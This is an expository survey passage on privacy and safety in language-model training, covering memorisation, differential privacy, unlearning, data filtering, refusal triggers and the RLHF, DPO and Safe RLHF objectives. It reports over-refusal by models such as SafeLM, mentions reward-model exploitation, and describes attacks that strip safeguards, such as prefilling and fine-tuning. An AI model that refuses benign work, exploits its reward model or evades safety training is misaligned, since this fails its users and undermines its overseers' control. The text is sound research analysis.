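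DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31 of the 200 addresses before this training and 74 after it. Its refusal rate was 8.78% both times, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the increase. Qwen3-8B, which refused much more often, produced one address before the training and ten after it, while its refusal rate fell from 86% to 81%. The models produced none of the invented addresses.

These figures come from the point in training when each model revealed the most, which makes the increase look somewhat larger. The experiment also covers only one type of personal data. DeepSeek refused so rarely that refusals cannot have protected most of the addresses. It seems to have stored them in its weights but been unable to retrieve them until training on unrelated facts improved its recall.

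### Removing identifiers and duplicates

The most direct remedy is to remove personal data from the corpus with filters like OpenAI's. These filters can recognise the format of a phone number but may miss a phrase such as "the only dentist in the village", which can identify someone just as well. The partly redacted interviews had the same weakness.

Deduplication reduces the repetition that leads models to memorise text. It finds passages that are identical or nearly identical and keeps one copy. It would reduce a hundred copies of a page containing a person's phone number to one, but it would not merge a hundred differently worded pages that give the same number. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research reporting that larger models also reproduce more of their training text.

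Mireshghallah and Li argue that people overrate the danger of verbatim memorisation from pretraining, especially for text that appears fewer than four times. If they are right, thorough deduplication would remove much of the risk, but sensitive data often recur in different places. They cite an audit of one large web archive that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of them on more than one page. The Enron email addresses probably recur too, since they come from message headers.

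Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers removed the email addresses that a model had revealed, retrained it, and found that it revealed others. They trained five more models on the original data to check that chance did not explain the result. They suggest that the newly revealed addresses had already been close to memorised, though less so than the ones removed. A company that grants deletion requests one at a time would therefore need to test for leaks again after each one.

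### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

D is the training dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one record removed or blanked out. M is the training procedure, which involves randomness, so M(D) can be a different model each time it is run. S is any set of possible models, for example all those that would complete "Jane Smith's phone number is" correctly. The inequality must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, in either order.

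With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose training without Jane's record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that gives her number. Training with her record can raise that chance to at most 2.72 in a million, plus δ, a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. The table leaves out δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance with the record, if it is one in a million without |
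|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 in a million |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.39 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | About 0.3% |
| 16 | About 8.9 million | No limit |

Researchers use epsilon values as high as 16 in differentially private training. Training at that level may still reduce memorisation in practice, but the formal guarantee provides almost no protection for a rare secret.

*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) derives a related limit, for δ = 0, on how much more likely a model is to get an example right because that example was in its training data. The increase can be at most 1 − e^(−ε), or about 0.63 for ε = 1. It can reach 0.63 only if the model would have been right about 37% of the time without training on that example. The limit is far tighter for a phone number that nobody could guess.

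The guarantee also holds whatever people later do to the model, as long as they do not use the record again. It would therefore still hold after further training on unrelated facts, the kind of training that made the Enron addresses easier to extract.

#### Clipping and noise

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how each training step works:

1. The software calculates a gradient for each record, which is the set of weight changes that would make that record more probable.
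2. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, the software shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, it divides a gradient of length 5 by five.
3. It adds up the shrunken gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It divides the total by the number of records and adjusts the weights.

Clipping limits how much an unusual record, such as a page with a rare phone number, can change the weights, and the noise hides its remaining influence. The developers then calculate ε and δ from the amount of noise, the share of the data used in each step and the number of steps.

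*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights that was pretrained entirely with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each training step used about 518,000 passages, because averaging over more passages reduces the effect of the noise. When the developers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the earlier Gemma models they compared, which were trained without differential privacy, had detectable memorisation.

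Private training made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8. VaultGemma's developers judged it about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

Differentially private training can also make models state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. The two models differ in more than privacy, but a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma scored 50.3%.

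In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, on invented facts, such as the capitals of imaginary countries. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so these thresholds are rough.

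Private training can keep a model from learning public facts as well as personal ones, because clipping and noise apply equally to a capital city and a home address. A model that hasn't learned a fact may still invent an answer instead of declining to give one. Invented answers caused the problem for the man who received calls meant for clinics and pharmacies, and private training could make them more common.

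#### A record or a person

The guarantee protects whatever the developers count as one record. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several documents or part of one. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record.

If Jane's number appears in one training sequence, it is protected at ε = 2. If it appears in a hundred, the guarantee covering all of them weakens to ε = 200, which gives no meaningful protection. Deduplication therefore remains important even with differentially private training.

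Protecting a person would require D′ to leave out everything about that person. This is feasible when the data come from user accounts, and Mireshghallah and Li cite work by Google that does it for fine-tuning, though it takes considerable computation. It is much harder for web text because no one has a list of every page that mentions Jane. Private fine-tuning also leaves the pretraining data unprotected, and VaultGemma's developers warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

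### Unlearning

Someone may ask a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. Retraining without the data would remove it, but would repeat most of the work of building the model. Unlearning methods try to reach a similar result by adjusting the existing weights. *Hubble* (2025) connects research on unlearning with legal rights such as the right to erasure in the European Union.

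A developer prepares a forget set, such as questions about Jane with her real details as answers, and a retain set of other material. A basic method then minimises

L(retain) − λ × L(forget)

where L is the average of −log P(answer | question) over each set, and λ sets the balance between them. L rises as an answer becomes less probable. If the probability of Jane's real address falls from 0.5 to 0.001, its contribution to L(forget) rises from 0.7 to 6.9. The retain term keeps the model from meeting the forget objective by producing nonsense for every question.

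Other methods use different scores for the same purpose. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a judge that rewards answers for being readable and for not revealing the target knowledge.

All of these scores depend on the model's outputs. Weights that still encode the address, but no longer produce it in answer to the questions in the forget set, score as well as weights that never encoded it. A changed answer is therefore consistent with both removal and suppression, and recent tests suggest that suppression is common:

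- In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), models that had supposedly lost certain facts still picked the true answer from a list of candidates 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the intact model. They needed no further training to do so.
- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearning mostly suppressed the usual wording of an answer. When researchers supplied that wording, the model still gave the name of a fictional author in about 90% of cases.
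- *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five methods and recovered some of the facts through direct questions. In most of the models, indirect questions recovered more.
- *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) examined activations and also concluded that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal.

Measures of overlap with the original text can mislead too. In one case in *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), a preference-based unlearning method reduced Qwen 2.5's overlap with the target text to between 0 and 0.017, where 1 is a complete match. But the overlap had been only 0.06 to 0.11 before unlearning. After unlearning, a test of whether the model had trained on the text succeeded almost every time, slightly more often than before.

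A model can sometimes reveal information from a deleted record without having kept the record, by inferring it from other facts. For example, if it has learned that Jane lives with her brother and has learned his address, it can work out hers. A model trained from scratch without Jane's record could do the same. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes finding the facts from which a model can infer a deleted one and removing the fewest needed to prevent the inference. This would protect Jane better, but the model would also lose true information about her brother, who may not have asked for that.

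The best way to check that unlearning has removed a record would be to compare the model with one retrained without that record, but few developers can afford the retraining. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists verifying removal as an open problem. Unlearning can still be worthwhile for a model that people can use only through a company's chat service, where suppression and output filters make disclosure less likely. It gives much weaker protection once anyone can download the weights and modify them.

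### Whether privacy belongs under safety alignment

Developers' policies, like the lists of harm categories described earlier, treat privacy as a matter of safety. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that a model should never give detailed instructions for "building a bomb or violating personal privacy."

Treating privacy as part of safety alignment makes sense where a model decides what to disclose, because post-training can improve those decisions. Mireshghallah and Li, who want privacy research to look beyond memorisation, recommend "privacy-specific alignment" during post-training.

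The case against grouping privacy with refusal is that the strongest protection for training data, differential privacy, is a property of the training procedure. Nobody can determine ε, which measures the strength of that protection, by reading a model's answers, and two models that behave identically in every test may have very different guarantees. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also treats behavior and training data separately. Its main measure of safety on difficult requests is the share of responses and actions that comply with policy. It mentions filtering of personal information under training data and gives no figure for how much remains.

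Privacy research has also developed largely apart from work on refusal. Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with leaks of training data or the exposure of users' conversations to or through a provider. The remaining papers covered the topics for which refusal and judgement matter most: 5.8% dealt with inferring personal attributes, 2.0% with leaks from a model's context, and 0.2% with gathering scattered facts about someone.

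It is reasonable to include privacy in a safety policy and to train models on the parts of privacy that depend on their decisions. But a privacy score based on refusals should not count as evidence about what a model has memorised, nor should a small ε count as evidence that a model will decline to disclose private information.

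## Choosing, filtering and writing the training data

Developers who scrub personal details from a corpus can treat other unwanted text similarly. Before pretraining, they can delete, rewrite or label harmful documents. For post-training, they assemble requests and answers. Small choices in this data, such as opening every refusal with the same words, can make a model decline harmless questions.

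### Filtering harmful text

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model's developers removed duplicate passages, "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal information from the data before training. They did the rest of their safety work in post-training, where they trained a separate copy of the model on safety data and then merged its behaviour with that of a more capable copy. They plan to add filters for individual harms.

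Lists of banned websites and words are easy to apply, but Wang and colleagues warn that they can remove a large amount of data. A word list that catches threats of rape will also catch court reports and advice for victims. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes filters that remove everything by authors who often post harmful material, including hateful posts that contain no offensive words.

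Trained classifiers can take more of the text into account. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used the ratings to develop two classifiers, one large and one small. Each document in the corpus receives the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but also produces more false alarms.

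*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a released version of the small classifier on chatbot answers. The classifier recognised 70% of the unsafe answers and 88% of the safe ones. Error rates on web pages may differ, but a filter with similar rates would leave a lot of harmful text in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens.

Filtering can still work well for keeping specialised knowledge out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on a corpus from which hazardous biology had been filtered. The models resisted fine-tuning meant to undo this protection for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

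Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared one of these filtered models with a model that was pretrained ordinarily and then put through unlearning. They fine-tuned both on school maths problems, which contain no biology. Accuracy on a four-choice test of hazardous biology rose from 24.6% to 25.2% in the filtered model, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the other model it rose from 28.1% to 36.3%, so unlearning had left at least some of the knowledge in the weights.

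### Rewriting harmful text

Deleting a document also removes any true information in it. Maini and colleagues want a model to learn about the Holocaust, for example, and how terrible it was. They therefore had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite harmful documents in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, which produced about 100 billion tokens of new text.

One of the originals is a caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains lynching and racism. The published extract adds context but leaves out Duluth, 1920 and the souvenirs, so rewriting can lose facts too.

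Maini and colleagues turned documents rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. Some requests involve discrimination or privacy violations, and others involve malware or physical harm. The researchers also turned these dialogues into educational articles and inserted warning tags into some of the harmful text. With all these changes, the attack success rate (another term for the harmful compliance rate) fell from 38.8% to 8.4% on safety benchmarks. The resulting model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion weights.

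#### Whether the protection lasts

Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Shang and colleagues tested whether safety pretraining prevents this. They compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, a standard model of the same design, after giving both the same safety post-training. They also trained a copy of SmolLM2 to imitate SafeLM. The copy wrote responses to prompts from SafeLM's training data, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards SafeLM's. They then fine-tuned all three models to solve school maths problems.

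| Model | Attack success before maths training | Attack success after | Average score on ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2 trained to imitate SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

Shang and colleagues take SafeLM's low ability scores as a sign that safety pretraining can make a model less useful. But they compare it with SmolLM2, which trained on about 11 trillion tokens, while SafeLM trained on about 600 billion, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference safety pretraining caused. Li and colleagues compared SafeLM with a model trained on only 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and SafeLM scored higher on general ability, 51.7 to 47.6.

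SafeLM refuses too much. It was helpful on 88.7% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. It refused to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, partly on the grounds that this was not "culturally appropriate", and it refused to help advertise nappies.

The imitating copy is the best evidence for safety pretraining, because it started from the same weights as the ordinary SmolLM2 and was equally capable. When Shang and colleagues used a teacher whose safety came only from post-training, attack success after the maths training was 15.8%, so imitation alone does not explain the benefit.

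The protection carried over less well to larger models of a different family. For Llama 3 8B, attack success after the maths training was 11.9% with SafeLM as the teacher and 16.7% without it. The advantage disappeared when at least 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful.

### Inserting safety reflections

Li and colleagues argue that a corpus free of harmful text can still produce a harmful model. To test this, they built an artificial world of 10,000 invented drugs and 1,500 health outcomes, in which the same fact can be stated in a harmless or a harmful way. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is harmless because a patient may need the warning, but "heart failure can be caused by drug B" is harmful because a would-be poisoner could learn from it which drug to use.

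They trained small models on different versions of this corpus and taught each to refuse harmful questions. They then attacked the models in two ways. In the first, called prefilling, they wrote the first word or words of the answer and made the model continue from there. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on harmless data.

Removing only the harmful sentences left attack success rates at 30.6% for prefilling and 43.2% after fine-tuning. The models had learned that drug B causes heart failure and could work backwards from that fact. Rewriting the harmful sentences as warnings led to higher attack success rates, 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that loss was unavoidable because some legitimate questions were about dangerous side effects.

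Li and colleagues propose adding safety reflections, which are short judgements about the preceding text:

1. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words.
2. A small guard model labels each passage as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as "Violent".
3. They insert the label after the passage.
4. After an unsafe label, they add a marker that ends the text.
5. They use the same format in post-training, so that the model also labels its own answers.

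In the artificial world, adding reflections to the filtered corpus reduced the attack success rate to 7.6% for prefilling and 2.2% after fine-tuning. The model answered 75.0% of legitimate questions correctly.

They also trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real web text. When a prefilling attack supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer, the model without reflections continued with unsafe content 64.2% of the time. The rate was 17.7% with reflections only in post-training, 65.5% with reflections only in pretraining, and 7.5% with both. Most of the improvement came from post-training, but adding reflections to pretraining as well more than halved the remaining failures. General ability scores hardly changed, at 46.8 compared with 47.6.

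In one example, a user asked how to break into a car and the attack supplied the start of a set of instructions. The model finished a garbled sentence about tools, labelled it "Unsafe: Non-violent Illegal Acts" and stopped.

This protection depends on who controls the model. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can mix a few of its own safety examples into a customer's data and make every answer begin with a reflection. Anyone who downloads the weights could remove both measures. When Li and colleagues did so, attack success rose from 0% to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

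### Whether a model should see harmful material

Researchers disagree about whether to keep harmful material out of the training data or to teach the model to recognise it. The main argument for keeping it out is that later training rarely removes what a model has learned. Maini and colleagues write that "alignment is *not* unlearning", and the biology results support this claim.

The argument against filtering is that a model cannot recognise what it has never seen. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* calls rigorous filtering a "double-edged sword" and notes that the developers of Llama 2 chose not to filter unsafe content comprehensively. They wanted the model to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, but warned that it could behave harmfully without careful alignment.

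Much of this disagreement goes away once we consider each harm separately. Making a biological weapon takes rare knowledge, which a model may be unable to reconstruct from the rest of its corpus. That makes filtering worth losing some useful biology, especially if the developer plans to release the weights. Filtering out slurs is less useful, because insulting an ethnic group takes no rare knowledge and a model that has never seen a slur will be bad at moderating a forum. Private phone numbers are easier to justify removing, because a model can learn to recognise a request for one without having seen any real person's number.

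Neither position does much about stereotypes. A corpus in which engineers are nearly always men may contain no harmful document to delete or label.

### Building a safety dataset

Developers write or generate most post-training data themselves, starting with requests for each harm category. Ji and colleagues built the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset around 19 harm categories, and language models wrote 77.6% of its about 44,600 prompts. For each category, the researchers drafted rules that a request should break and selected 30 examples. A model then wrote new requests at three levels of severity. A model also added a plausible background. For example, a question about poison came with a complaint about a boss who docks the user's pay.

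People or a well-behaved model can then write good answers for supervised fine-tuning. Preference data must also include worse ones, so Ji and colleagues sampled answers from three models built on Llama. For each prompt, a model wrote one answer and ten alternatives. Software kept the three alternatives least similar to the first answer and discarded garbled text. The dataset has about 265,000 question-answer pairs.

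Annotators and an AI model then labelled each pair for harm category and severity. The table shows how the severity levels apply to discrimination and privacy.

| Severity | General meaning | Discrimination | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight harm that needs no outside help | One prejudiced remark in an informal setting | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Harm that needs official or professional intervention | Refusing to serve a social group | Disclosing someone's health records |
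| Severe | Harm to groups that needs a national or international response | Organised hate speech that could incite violence | A breach exposing millions of personal records |

The severity scale depends heavily on how many people suffer. A single death counts as moderate, so helping a stalker find one person's home could not count as severe. The moderate category contains about 72.5% of the unsafe pairs and therefore covers very different harms.

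The dataset also contains about 166,800 comparisons between answers. In some, annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and in others they gave one overall ranking. A model based on Llama 3 beat its original version on harmlessness in 92.5% of comparisons after training with separate rankings, and in 86.8% after training with overall rankings. The two trained versions also used different training methods, so the type of ranking may not explain the whole difference. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the data focuses on English and that medical, legal and financial uses need labels from specialists.

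To limit over-refusal, developers add harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with ordinary instruction data such as requests to summarise a text. In *Refuse without Refusal*, for example, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples.

### Refusal triggers

The mixture of harmful and harmless requests matters because a model can learn to use any feature of a request that predicts a refusal. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 harmful requests with refusals and 9,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. The word "kill" appears in 50 of the harmful requests and one of the harmless ones. Refusing every request that contains "kill" would be right 98% of the time. A model that learns this rule will also refuse harmless requests, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

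Adding 10,000 harmless requests about cooking and travel would leave the figure at 98%, because none of them contains the word "kill". Adding 49 harmless requests that do contain it would reduce the figure to 50%. The word alone would then not indicate whether to refuse, and the model would have to use the rest of the sentence.

Xue and colleagues apply the same idea to all the harmless parts of a harmful request, which they call refusal triggers. One of their harmful requests is about how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. GPT-4o rewrote it as a request to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

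They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 without safety training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary examples. Its refusal rate on such harmless versions rose from 3.6% to 71.4%. After training, it also refused 45.4% of loose paraphrases, such as "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment". The model was therefore more likely to refuse harmless requests that were closer to the harmful training data.

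As a remedy, Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, with 248 harmless examples based on the triggers. The table gives results for the same Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | With about 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
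| Difficult borderline requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training on the matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but also increased compliance with harmful requests. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but all three refusal rates in the table are higher than before safety training. The general examples may also look worse here than they usually are, because refusing 96% of school maths problems is an extreme result. Kim and Kim's models were trained with far fewer ordinary examples and still solved such problems.

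Better evidence for the explanation comes from matched examples that the researchers made less similar to the harmful requests. With the least similar examples, the refusal rate for ordinary requests rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, while the share of harmful requests not refused fell from 8.0% to 4.2%.

Refusal triggers might also explain why some models refuse harmless prompts about Jewish people. If the safety data mentions Jews mainly in hateful requests, the word "Jewish" becomes a cue to refuse. If every version of a request were hateful, swapping group names, as in counterfactual data augmentation, would just spread the problem to other groups. To avoid this, the developer would need harmless requests that name each group.

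### Stock phrases and reasons

Kim and Kim looked for the cause of over-refusal in the training data's answers instead of its requests. A typical refusal in a safety dataset is a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by a reason. They trained otherwise identical models on different parts of these refusals. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmless requests that look harmful and with harmful requests.

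| Refusals in the training data | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

The model trained on complete refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and advised caution with balloons, while the model trained only on reasons for refusing gave instructions. When asked how to blow up a house, the second model responded that this was illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions, so it still refused in effect.

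Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason in the training data. Although this opening contains no words of refusal, the model still complied with only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests. With 15 different refusal phrases instead of one, it complied with 55%. A fixed opening seems to let the model learn which words in a request call for that opening, and then continue in the usual way, without learning much about why the request is harmful. A reason that names the act, such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal", ties the answer more closely to the request.

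In another experiment, similar to the "kill" example, Kim and Kim divided their harmful training requests among five keywords and added the stock phrase only to answers about one keyword at a time. They then tested 50 harmless requests for each keyword. Compliance with "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72% when the phrase was added to "shoot" answers. Compliance with "kill" requests fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three requests, when it was added to "kill" answers. Compliance with "money" requests fell from 60% to 36% when the phrase was added to "money" answers, but it also fell to 42% when the phrase was added to answers about any other keyword. A stock phrase can thus affect requests about keywords it didn't accompany in training.

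Training on reasons alone slightly reduces safety. Compliance with the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral 7B, but the average rate of harmful compliance hardly changed on four sets of jailbreak prompts.

It also makes refusals harder for users to recognise and for Xue and colleagues' keyword search to detect. That search would count "It is highly illegal and dangerous" as compliance. Varied refusal phrases would be clearer but would reduce over-refusal less.

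### What a data screen can miss

Developers often check training data with a classifier that judges one example at a time. This check would miss a refusal trigger or an overused phrase because these problems, like the bias in the hiring example, show up only across many examples. Data can also pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* by having Claude write such data for a small research model.

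## Training methods: demonstrations, preferences, constraints and written rules

A developer can train on the same examples in several ways, and the choice affects what the model learns. Suppose a dataset contains a request for a private person's address, a polite refusal, and an answer that gives the address. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the refusal, while preference methods use both responses. Constrained methods score each response separately for helpfulness and harm. In rule-based methods, a model writes or grades responses according to a written policy.

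### Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers

Supervised fine-tuning minimises

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Here x is the request, y is the desired answer, yₜ is its token at position t, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token. If the model assigns the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.05, that word adds 3.0 to the loss. A later word with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

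A demonstration can show tone, format and partial refusals, such as withholding an address but suggesting another way to reach the person. It can't show whether a curt refusal is better or worse than a leaked address, because both are missing from the data. The model also learns from text that someone else wrote, so it gets no correction for its own mistakes.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good demonstrations are expensive and that harmlessness and politeness are hard to capture in a single "correct" answer. People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

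### Reward models and the penalty for moving away

To learn from such choices, developers sample pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model r to predict the choice. The usual assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The reward model's loss for each pair of answers is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where r is the model's score and σ is the logistic function. If a refusal scores 2 and an answer that leaks an address scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose the refusal 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. The model can therefore rank two harmful answers correctly without its scores showing that both are harmful.

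Reinforcement learning then changes the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalizes the new model for moving away from π_ref, the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model may drift far from π_ref and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

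The best possible solution has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the starting model refuses the address request 10% of the time and gives the address otherwise, and the refusal's reward is one point higher. With β = 1, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of e, or 2.72, and the model refuses 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and it refuses 99.96% of the time. A weak penalty makes safety training more effective, but it magnifies the effect of a one-point error in the reward model just as much.

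### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution above to express the reward through the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x

The last term is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when they are compared. Substituting this into the loss for the reward model gives

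L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋))])

where y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the other one. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as π_ref, calculates both answers' probabilities under both models, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

At the start, the two models are identical, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training increases the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and reduces that of the leaked address by 3. The difference between the log-ratios is then 5. With β = 0.1,

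L = −log σ(0.1 × 5) = −log 0.622 = 0.474

The next update weights this pair at 0.38 instead of 0.5 because the model already favours the right answer. A pair with a difference of −5 would get a weight of 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

The formula also has a weakness. The difference is still 5, and the loss still 0.474, if the refusal's log-probability falls by 1 and the address's falls by 6. But the refusal is then only 37% as likely as at the start, and some third answer, possibly a different address, has become more likely.

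Preference labels can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is safe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to check two popular datasets. It judged 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe, because "preferred" there means only the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it judged 87.2% of the rejected answers safe. DPO on a pair whose preferred answer is unsafe can make a harmful answer more probable, but the researchers go too far in calling the PKU-SafeRLHF labels effectively inverted, since the less harmful answer is still preferred.

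### Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) measure helpfulness and harm separately in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators rank each pair of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model C. The labels give the cost a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks, so a positive cost means an answer is harmful and a negative cost means it is harmless.

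The ideal would be to maximise reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Dai and colleagues consider this too hard to guarantee and limit the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. The method uses a multiplier λ, which sets how heavily harm counts against R, and alternates two steps. The first trains the language model to maximise R − λC. The second raises λ if the average cost is above the limit and lowers it if the average cost is below.

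Suppose answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5, and answer B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.5. Their scores are

A: 2 − 1.5λ
B: 1 + 0.5λ

The scores are equal at λ = 0.5. A scores higher below that value, and B scores higher above it. If λ starts at 0, the model moves towards A, the average cost exceeds the limit, and λ rises until B scores higher.

With d = 0, a model that gives A a quarter of the time and B otherwise has an average reward of 1.25, compared with 1 for always giving B. Its average cost is 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0, which meets the limit, so the constraint permits a harmful answer in one case out of four. Setting d to 0.5 would rule A out. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that address this weakness, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

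Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of their method to Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. On their own test prompts, human annotators marked 53.1% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.5% after training. Both human and GPT-4 judges also rated the trained model more helpful. The researchers tried seven fixed values of the multiplier, from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well as adjusting it during training. Annotators also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

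#### When several harms share one cost

The mathematics of constrained training allows a separate cost function and limit for each harm. Dai and colleagues instead used one cost function for 14 harm categories and counted an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

A single limit on average cost hides which harm is causing the problem. Suppose half of the training requests concern private information and half concern hateful content. If answers to the first kind have an average cost of +1 and answers to the second kind −1, the overall average is 0. The model meets the limit even though it handles privacy badly, because its good performance on hateful content offsets the leaks. With separate limits, the multiplier for privacy would rise until the penalty discouraged leaks, while the one for hateful content could stay at zero.

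A shared multiplier can also cause needless refusals. If leaks raise the average cost above the limit, training penalizes every category more heavily, including those where the model is already cautious enough.

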